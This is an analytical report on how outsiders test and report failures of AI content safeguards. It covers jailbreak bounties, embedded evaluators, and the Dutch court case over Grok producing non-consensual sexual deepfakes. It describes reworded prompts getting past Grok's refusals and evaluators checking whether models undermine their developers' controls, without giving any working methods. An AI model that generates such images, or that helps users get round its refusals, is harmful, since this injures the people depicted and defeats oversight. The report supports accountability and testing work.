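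The most likely penalty for testing that breaks a company's terms of use is a ban, which can end a test halfway and prevent a later retest from the same account. It can also distort the results, because a careful tester who stops after a warning will probably report fewer failures than a determined attacker who opens new accounts would find. The company could also sue for breach of contract or, depending on the country, invoke laws against unauthorised access to computers. Even if it never sues, the possibility may make a university's lawyers reluctant to approve the test.

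Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a two-part remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to take legal action against people who test its product in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts for this testing.

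One objection is that attackers would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers in advance, or that developers could give suspended researchers a proper appeal. Vetting would help with bans, but testers would again need someone's approval, which is part of the problem vetting is meant to solve. A developer's promise not to sue is easier to defend because it can depend on what the tester did. It could cover someone who reported a bypass and kept it private until the developer had time to fix it, but not someone who sold it. However, the developer can give up only its own claims, so the promise does not bind a prosecutor or a person whose photo the tester used without permission.

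### Reporting a failure

A tester who gets past a block then has to decide whom to tell. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) recommends a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. A shared system matters because the same jailbreak often works on several developers' models.

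Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that in August 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran bug bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers had to apply, sign an NDA and accept the company's grading against a rubric they could not see. Anthropic's terms barred participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its consent.

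These terms make a developer's assurances harder to check. If a participant breaks a block and the company repairs it, the public may never learn that the assurance was false for a time. The company can describe the bounty's results in its own words, and participants who disagree may be unable to contradict it.

Anthropic treats cybersecurity differently. After the dispute over Fable 5, it opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit one without an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Anthropic does not pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw the model. That is plausible, but the subject may matter too, because developers can patch a software flaw after it is revealed, while nobody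 can withdraw instructions for a biological weapon.

Other companies offered less. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they had. Google argued that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and directed people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, but the buttons gave them no way to explain how a jailbreak worked. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. xAI may have acted on the email, but Barton-Cooper had no way to find out.

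Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to cover harmful answers and full prompts, but to let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, coordinate repairs and publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. They compare it to the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software vulnerabilities in this way since 1988. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI systems to that centre.

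Such statistics would let readers compare a developer's assurances with a record it did not write. But a clearinghouse's collection of working jailbreaks would be an attractive target for thieves, and developers would have to agree to take part. Some may prefer that no record exist, because evidence that a company knew about a risk could help people who later sue it, as legal scholars have warned.

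### When the test is a crime

Some blocks are illegal to test. In Britain it is a crime to make an indecent image of a child, including a computer-generated one that looks like a photograph, and wanting to check a filter is not a general defence. Anyone who asked an image generator for such a picture would risk prosecution if the block failed, and might risk it even if the block held, because the request could count as an attempt.

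X's January 2026 promise about "real people" covered children, but the Reuters reporters tested Grok with photos of themselves and one another. They could not lawfully have run the same test on pictures of children. Results for adults are weak evidence of how a system handles pictures of children, because the developer may have a separate and stricter check for those. Developers cannot lawfully try to produce the material either, even to test their own safeguards.

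In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise organisations to test whether an AI model can produce child sexual abuse material. These could be AI developers or child protection organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and gets them removed. The proposal also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. It would not protect testers without authorisation, so a journalist or academic planning a test would need to confirm that the provisions were in force and that an authorisation covered the work.

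Even an authorised test would be hard for others to check, because the tester could not publish the pictures or give them to outside graders. Readers would have to rely on the tester's count, so a result from a child protection organisation would be more credible than one from a developer testing its own product.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons for some restrictions. A filter is easier to evade if attackers know its rules. User logs contain private conversations, such as teenagers telling ChatGPT about suicide or eating disorders, and users have not agreed to let outside researchers read them. Publishing a working bypass can also harm people. If a journalist printed the exact prompt that made Grok undress someone in a photo, readers could use it on a classmate's picture the same evening.

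Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds commercial secrets, such as details of computing power and training, to the reasons for withholding information. These are reasons to keep the filter, the logs and the bypass from the public, but much weaker reasons to keep them from an assessor who has agreed to confidentiality. They also do not justify withholding a simple failure rate, because an attacker would learn very little from it about how to succeed.

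In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that independent oversight was largely absent from AI developers' published safety policies. They scored the policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent. Seven of the twelve scored zero even for involving internal auditors, who work for the company.

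These scores measure written commitments, so a company that let outsiders test its models without promising to do so would get no credit. Nuclear power is also a demanding comparison for such a young industry. But a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. The commitments also often use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it difficult to establish that a company has broken a commitment.

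### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to bring outside assessors into their offices. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues for this practice because many risks depend on the procedures around a model, including whether a company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. An outsider testing a finished model can't check this. Although Apollo was hoping to do such work itself, its point clearly applies to filters. For example, an assessor inside xAI could have found out which restrictions applied to the Grok website without sending it any pictures.

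Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff work with company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's risk assessment teams do. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside banks, but regulators send those examiners and banks cannot turn them away, whereas Anthropic chose METR.

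OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of access were narrower than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access".

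| Assessor and company | Who chooses | Access | Who can redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Anthropic, which also decides what counts as sensitive |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with agreed models and records | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
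| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each member of staff | A handful of models for six weeks from early December | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can redact them, which matters a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. From a similar report on a filter, readers might learn that the block works well but not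 how often it fails. They would be trusting METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement, but they could not check it.

Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a filter had been off for a week, Apollo would need logs or OpenAI's confirmation before reporting it. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

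Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. If OpenAI counted an unfiltered copy of a public model as internal-only, Transluce could not publish a test of the block that compared the two. Transluce will give its unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people outside OpenAI's management would see the full results. OpenAI decides on requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

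In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. Safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

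The scope of these assessments limits their use for checking claims about blocked capabilities as much as the testers' access does. OpenAI's first phase concentrates on how models behave during training and inside the company. Apollo, for example, will look for models that try to undermine their developers' controls. METR is also expected to test OpenAI's monitoring. None of the announced work is mainly about whether the filters on a public product block what OpenAI says they block.

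*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay protects users if the problem is a working bypass. The assessors' report should still describe the block as it was before the repair, because otherwise readers would learn only that the latest version had passed.

### Auditors under the White House accord

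The White House Accord on Super Intelligence may bring outside reviewers to more companies. According to Anthropic, signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz thinks that is plausible. If so, a company can keep the pledge by choosing its own assessors and giving them much less access than an employee has.

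Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. An evaluator paid by the company could struggle to stay financially independent, especially if the company is one of its largest clients. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them. Public funding would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess, and a public body could also choose the evaluator.

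An auditor also needs data on how often a block fails. If xAI still can't count the harmful deepfakes that the standalone Grok produces, even an auditor with full access would have to get the company to start counting them before anyone could check its assurances.

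## How courts and regulators weigh a test against an assurance

When an outsider produces a forbidden picture and the company replies that its safeguards work, a court has to decide which side must prove more. Claimants in civil cases normally have to prove what they allege, but in these disputes the company holds most of the evidence. In March 2026, a Dutch judge required much less proof from the outsider than from the company.

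### Offlimits against xAI and X

On 4 February 2026, Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit that fights online sexual abuse, demanded that xAI and X stop Grok from undressing real people without their consent and from producing child sexual abuse material. It got no reply, so it began summary proceedings, a fast procedure in which a judge can issue provisional orders. The judgment of the Amsterdam District Court (2026), in case C/13/783613, reproduces the reply the companies' lawyers sent on 6 March.

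The lawyers wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok's current image functions permit either kind of picture. This assurance was much broader than X's January post because it covered the Grok feature inside X, the chatbot on Grok.com and the @grok account. They said the worldwide safeguards for real people were in place by 20 January. They also wrote that since about 4 January Grok had been "precluded from responding" to requests for sexualised content involving minors, including attempts to get round the block.

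When the two sides met on 9 March, Offlimits said its tests had still produced such material but gave no details. The lawyers wrote the same day to ask for the account, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results, which is roughly what a good test log contains. After the meeting Offlimits ran Grok again, and on 11 March it sent the companies examples. It said that making illegal images was still easy with a free or a paid account.

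One example was a video Grok had made from a photo of a real person, showing that person in a sexualised setting. The companies did not dispute that Grok had made it without checking for consent.

#### Why the judge doubted the assurance

The judge found problems in the companies' account even before considering the video. The companies had argued that generating child abuse material with Grok was impossible, but also that nobody could technically guarantee 100 per cent compliance. They could have reconciled these claims by saying that they knew of no way past the block but could not rule one out, which would have been a weaker assurance than the one their lawyers gave. The judge also asked why the January measures seemed to cover Grok in X and the website but not the standalone app.

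The video then gave the judge reasonable doubt about the companies' certainty, because Offlimits had apparently made it on the day of their denial. But the judgment's own chronology dates the denial to 6 March, three days before the test, and the letter of 9 March was the request for details. The error matters little, since the companies maintained their denial in court.

The companies replied that they had repeated Offlimits' prompts and that Grok in X had refused them. The judge found this insufficient, and a later refusal in one interface is weak evidence that the capability has been blocked.

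The evidence about children was less clear. Offlimits submitted sexualised images of an invented girl whom it described as about 14, but the judge could not establish that the figure was a minor and did not rule on the images' legal status. The companies admitted that they never tested prompts specifying a minor's age because the law forbids it. The judge considered this inconsistent with their claim that such prompts could not work. That reasoning is a little harsh on companies that cannot lawfully run the test, but they could have made a weaker claim.

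Golunova (2026) stresses in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, a legal summary of the case, that the companies had failed to show that their measures worked. Offlimits only had to make it plausible that doubt was justified, and the companies then had to dispel that doubt with concrete evidence. Offlimits' director, Robbert Hoving, said "The burden is on the company" in a Reuters report published by Cyprus Mail as *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026).

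xAI also argued that users make the pictures and Grok is only their tool. The judge answered that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is liable for them itself.

#### The order

| Company | What the order of 26 March prohibits |
|---|---|
| xAI | Undressing people who live in the Netherlands, partly or wholly, without their express consent; making or distributing child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands |
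| X Internet Unlimited Company, which runs X in Europe | Offering Grok on X while xAI breaks either ban |
| X Corp., which runs X elsewhere | Offering Grok on X while xAI breaks the ban on undressing |

Each company owes €100,000 for every day or part of a day on which it disobeys the order, up to €10 million. Each must also confirm to Offlimits in writing that it has complied and explain how, or face the same penalty. This gives Offlimits a specific account to test, although the judge did not require anyone independent to verify it.

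The judge cited the companies' certainty as a reason for attaching penalties to the order, and added that they would owe nothing if generating such material was impossible, as they claimed. Read literally, the order allows no failures.

Offlimits (2026) maintains that the ban applies worldwide, because Grok doesn't check where the people in its pictures live. The order protects only residents of the Netherlands, but xAI probably couldn't be sure of obeying it without a general block. The sexualised pictures that NBC News found on X in April would breach the order only if they showed someone who lived in the Netherlands. There seems to have been no appeal ruling by early December 2026.

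The judgment does not settle how well Grok's safeguards worked. It was provisional, and the judge gave no count of Offlimits' attempts.

### What the regulators can demand

Two regulators had opened cases before Offlimits went to court, and both can obtain evidence that Offlimits could not. They are examining whether X met its legal duties. X could have breached those duties even if its January post was entirely accurate, so neither regulator has to decide whether X's assurance was true.

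The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. X also had to send the Commission a special risk report before deploying Grok functions with a critical effect on those risks, and failing to send it would be a breach even if nobody had ever obtained a forbidden picture.

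In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a low risk. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X could not leave it out of the reports. If the Commission agrees, X will find it harder to limit its responsibility to one surface, as it did when its promise covered only the Grok account.

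The Commission can request information, carry out inspections and impose interim measures, as The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act* explains. It also ordered X to keep its Grok documents until the end of 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X Over AI Chatbot's Role*. Those documents could show what X knew about the block when it made its promise. The case was still undecided on 3 December.

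Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened its investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it can send legally binding requests for information and fine a company that answers late, incompletely or inaccurately. An outsider who asks xAI how a filter works has no such power. Ofcom can also run tests itself. Its *Transparency notice* (2023), which it updates as new work begins, records research on X and on Grok within X in February and March 2026, using accounts it managed. Ofcom can therefore compare what it sees as a user with what X tells it under threat of a fine.

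Ofcom's legal authority is narrower than its access. The Act generally doesn't cover pictures that a chatbot makes privately without searching the internet, so Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok, where most of the press tests had succeeded. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, is investigating both X and xAI, including whether they built in appropriate safeguards.

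| | European Commission | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|
| Part of Grok covered | Grok's functions within X | Grok on X |
| Evidence | Information requests, inspections, preserved documents | Binding information requests, its own tests |
| Main question | Did X properly assess and reduce the risks? | Did X take proportionate measures against illegal content? |
| Maximum fine | 6 per cent of worldwide turnover | £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

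According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, the regulator had narrowed the case to illegal content and was still gathering evidence. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must first issue a provisional notice and let X respond. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) made a decision sound closer than it was. It reported in October that the investigation had entered a new phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties.

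Ofcom narrowed the case partly because it had found that, under certain conditions, accounts without a completed age check could still see pornography on X. X changed its systems at once, and Ofcom set that part of the case aside without ruling on whether the earlier safeguards had been adequate.

Ofcom would also need stronger evidence than Offlimits did to get an urgent court order. Griffiths (2026), who heads Ofcom's online safety work, explains in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, that even an interim order to disrupt a service requires proof that the provider is probably breaking its duties. In practice, this takes about as much evidence as a full order. He suggests letting Ofcom apply when it has grounds to suspect a breach and the risk is urgent and serious. That would be closer to the Amsterdam standard, but blocking a whole site also affects millions of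 lawful users, which is a good reason to require stronger evidence from the regulator.

### Deceptive claims in the United States

US consumer law deals more directly with the assurance. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to their choices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. A company can therefore break the law by giving an assurance without adequate evidence, even if the assurance later turns out to be true.

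In December 2024 the FTC alleged that IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software, lacked adequate evidence for its claim that nobody could trick its system with a photo or video. Outside tests can also help contradict a claim. In 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate when independent testing had found 53 per cent accuracy on general text. Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

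X's January statement that it had taken measures "to prevent" certain edits would probably count as a factual claim, and X would have to produce the tests it relied on. "Zero tolerance" may be too vague to count. X could argue that it promised something only about the Grok account, but the FTC looks at the overall impression on a reasonable reader, and even news headlines described the promise too broadly. It would be harder to show that the statement affected consumers' choices, because many of the people in the pictures had never used Grok. The lawyers' letter of 6 March was more categorical, but it went to an opponent in a lawsuit, so consumer law would probably not apply to it.

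A state can also ban the images or the tools that make them, whatever a company has promised. Minnesota bans fake nude images made with AI. In September a federal judge left the ban in force while xAI challenges its constitutionality, according to Nieuws.nl's *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (2026).

### The EU ban on nudification tools

The EU took a similar course. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has prohibited certain systems that create sexual or intimate pictures of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) reports that companies may not market a system built for this purpose, nor one without reasonable safety measures to prevent such use. The second rule is more important for general image generators such as Grok.

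*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the rule as covering output that is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" when the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" technical safeguards. An outsider's test could help to establish the first condition by producing the output with ordinarily worded prompts, which would suggest it was foreseeable, and the second by repeating those prompts to see whether the output recurs. It is less clear whether a prompt that works one time in 50 would qualify.

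In March the European Parliament had proposed exempting systems with "effective" safety measures, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final wording seems easier for companies to meet, because a measure can be reasonable and still fail sometimes. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists refusal training, classifiers on requests and answers, and checks on finished output, apparently as examples of suitable safeguards. Most of these block the capability at the interface, so a company can probably comply without removing it from the model.

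The ban also covers less than X's promise did. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, the ban concerns an identifiable person's intimate parts and sexually explicit material. A picture of a real woman in a bikini would contradict X's January promise but probably would not break the new law.

### Does one bad picture prove that the safeguards are inadequate?

If an outsider obtains a picture that a company had to prevent, this shows that the company's measures were inadequate when the company promised that the picture was impossible or the law requires a result. For example, xAI violates the Amsterdam order each time Grok undresses a Dutch resident without consent, however good its filters are. But the DSA, the Online Safety Act and the nudification ban require reasonable or proportionate measures, so a company can comply even if its measures sometimes fail.

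Under these laws, the weight of one picture depends on how hard it was to get. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 requests, a tester who makes ten independent requests has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a failure, while one who makes 5,000 has a 99 per cent chance. A picture obtained after ten ordinary requests is therefore strong evidence that the safeguard fails more often than once in 1,000, but a picture obtained after 5,000 is not. Offlimits' case would have been stronger if the judgment had recorded how many attempts Offlimits made. The same caution applies to a single reported bypass like the one that led the US government to restrict Fable 5.

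The European Commission looks at the pattern of a company's measures instead of individual failures. On 3 December, it criticised Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) for not adapting to tactics that scammers used repeatedly on Facebook and Instagram, even though the risk stayed largely unchanged over four annual reports. On this approach, a company's response to a reported failure matters as much as the failure. The decision on Meta is preliminary, but the same reasoning would count against X if it left a known gap open.

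xAI told the Amsterdam court that it could not stop all abuse and should not pay for what malicious users do. The first half is true of every developer. The second is more persuasive when a user has to work hard to defeat a safeguard. In July xAI sued a man in South Carolina whom it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports. According to PCWPlus' *Beperelte egyik felhasználóját az xAI a Grokkal készített deepfake-ek miatt*, xAI alleges that Grok refused him several times and that he tried again with reworded instructions, using two accounts between December and 18 February.

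If those allegations are true, he deserves much of the blame. But rewording a prompt is the most predictable way to attack a filter, so a reasonable safeguard has to allow for it. If any of the alleged material dates from after 4 January, the complaint would also contradict the lawyers' statement that Grok could no longer respond to such attempts.

Reasonable effort is easier to judge when there is something to compare it with. Rival chatbots refused all of Reuters' prompts in January, which suggests that xAI could have done far better with existing methods. The defence that no safeguard is perfect is stronger for cybersecurity, where a stricter filter hinders honest users more.

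A company that relies on this defence should also be able to say how often its safeguard fails. Otherwise it could make the same defence whether the safeguard failed one time in a million or one time in two. xAI had no failure-rate figure for the standalone Grok.

Companies may respond to rulings like the Amsterdam one by promising less. Weeks after the ruling, X told NBC News only that it had "extensive safeguards", a claim that no single picture could disprove. More cautious wording may protect a company from a charge of deception, but it does not change the company's duties under the DSA and the nudification ban.
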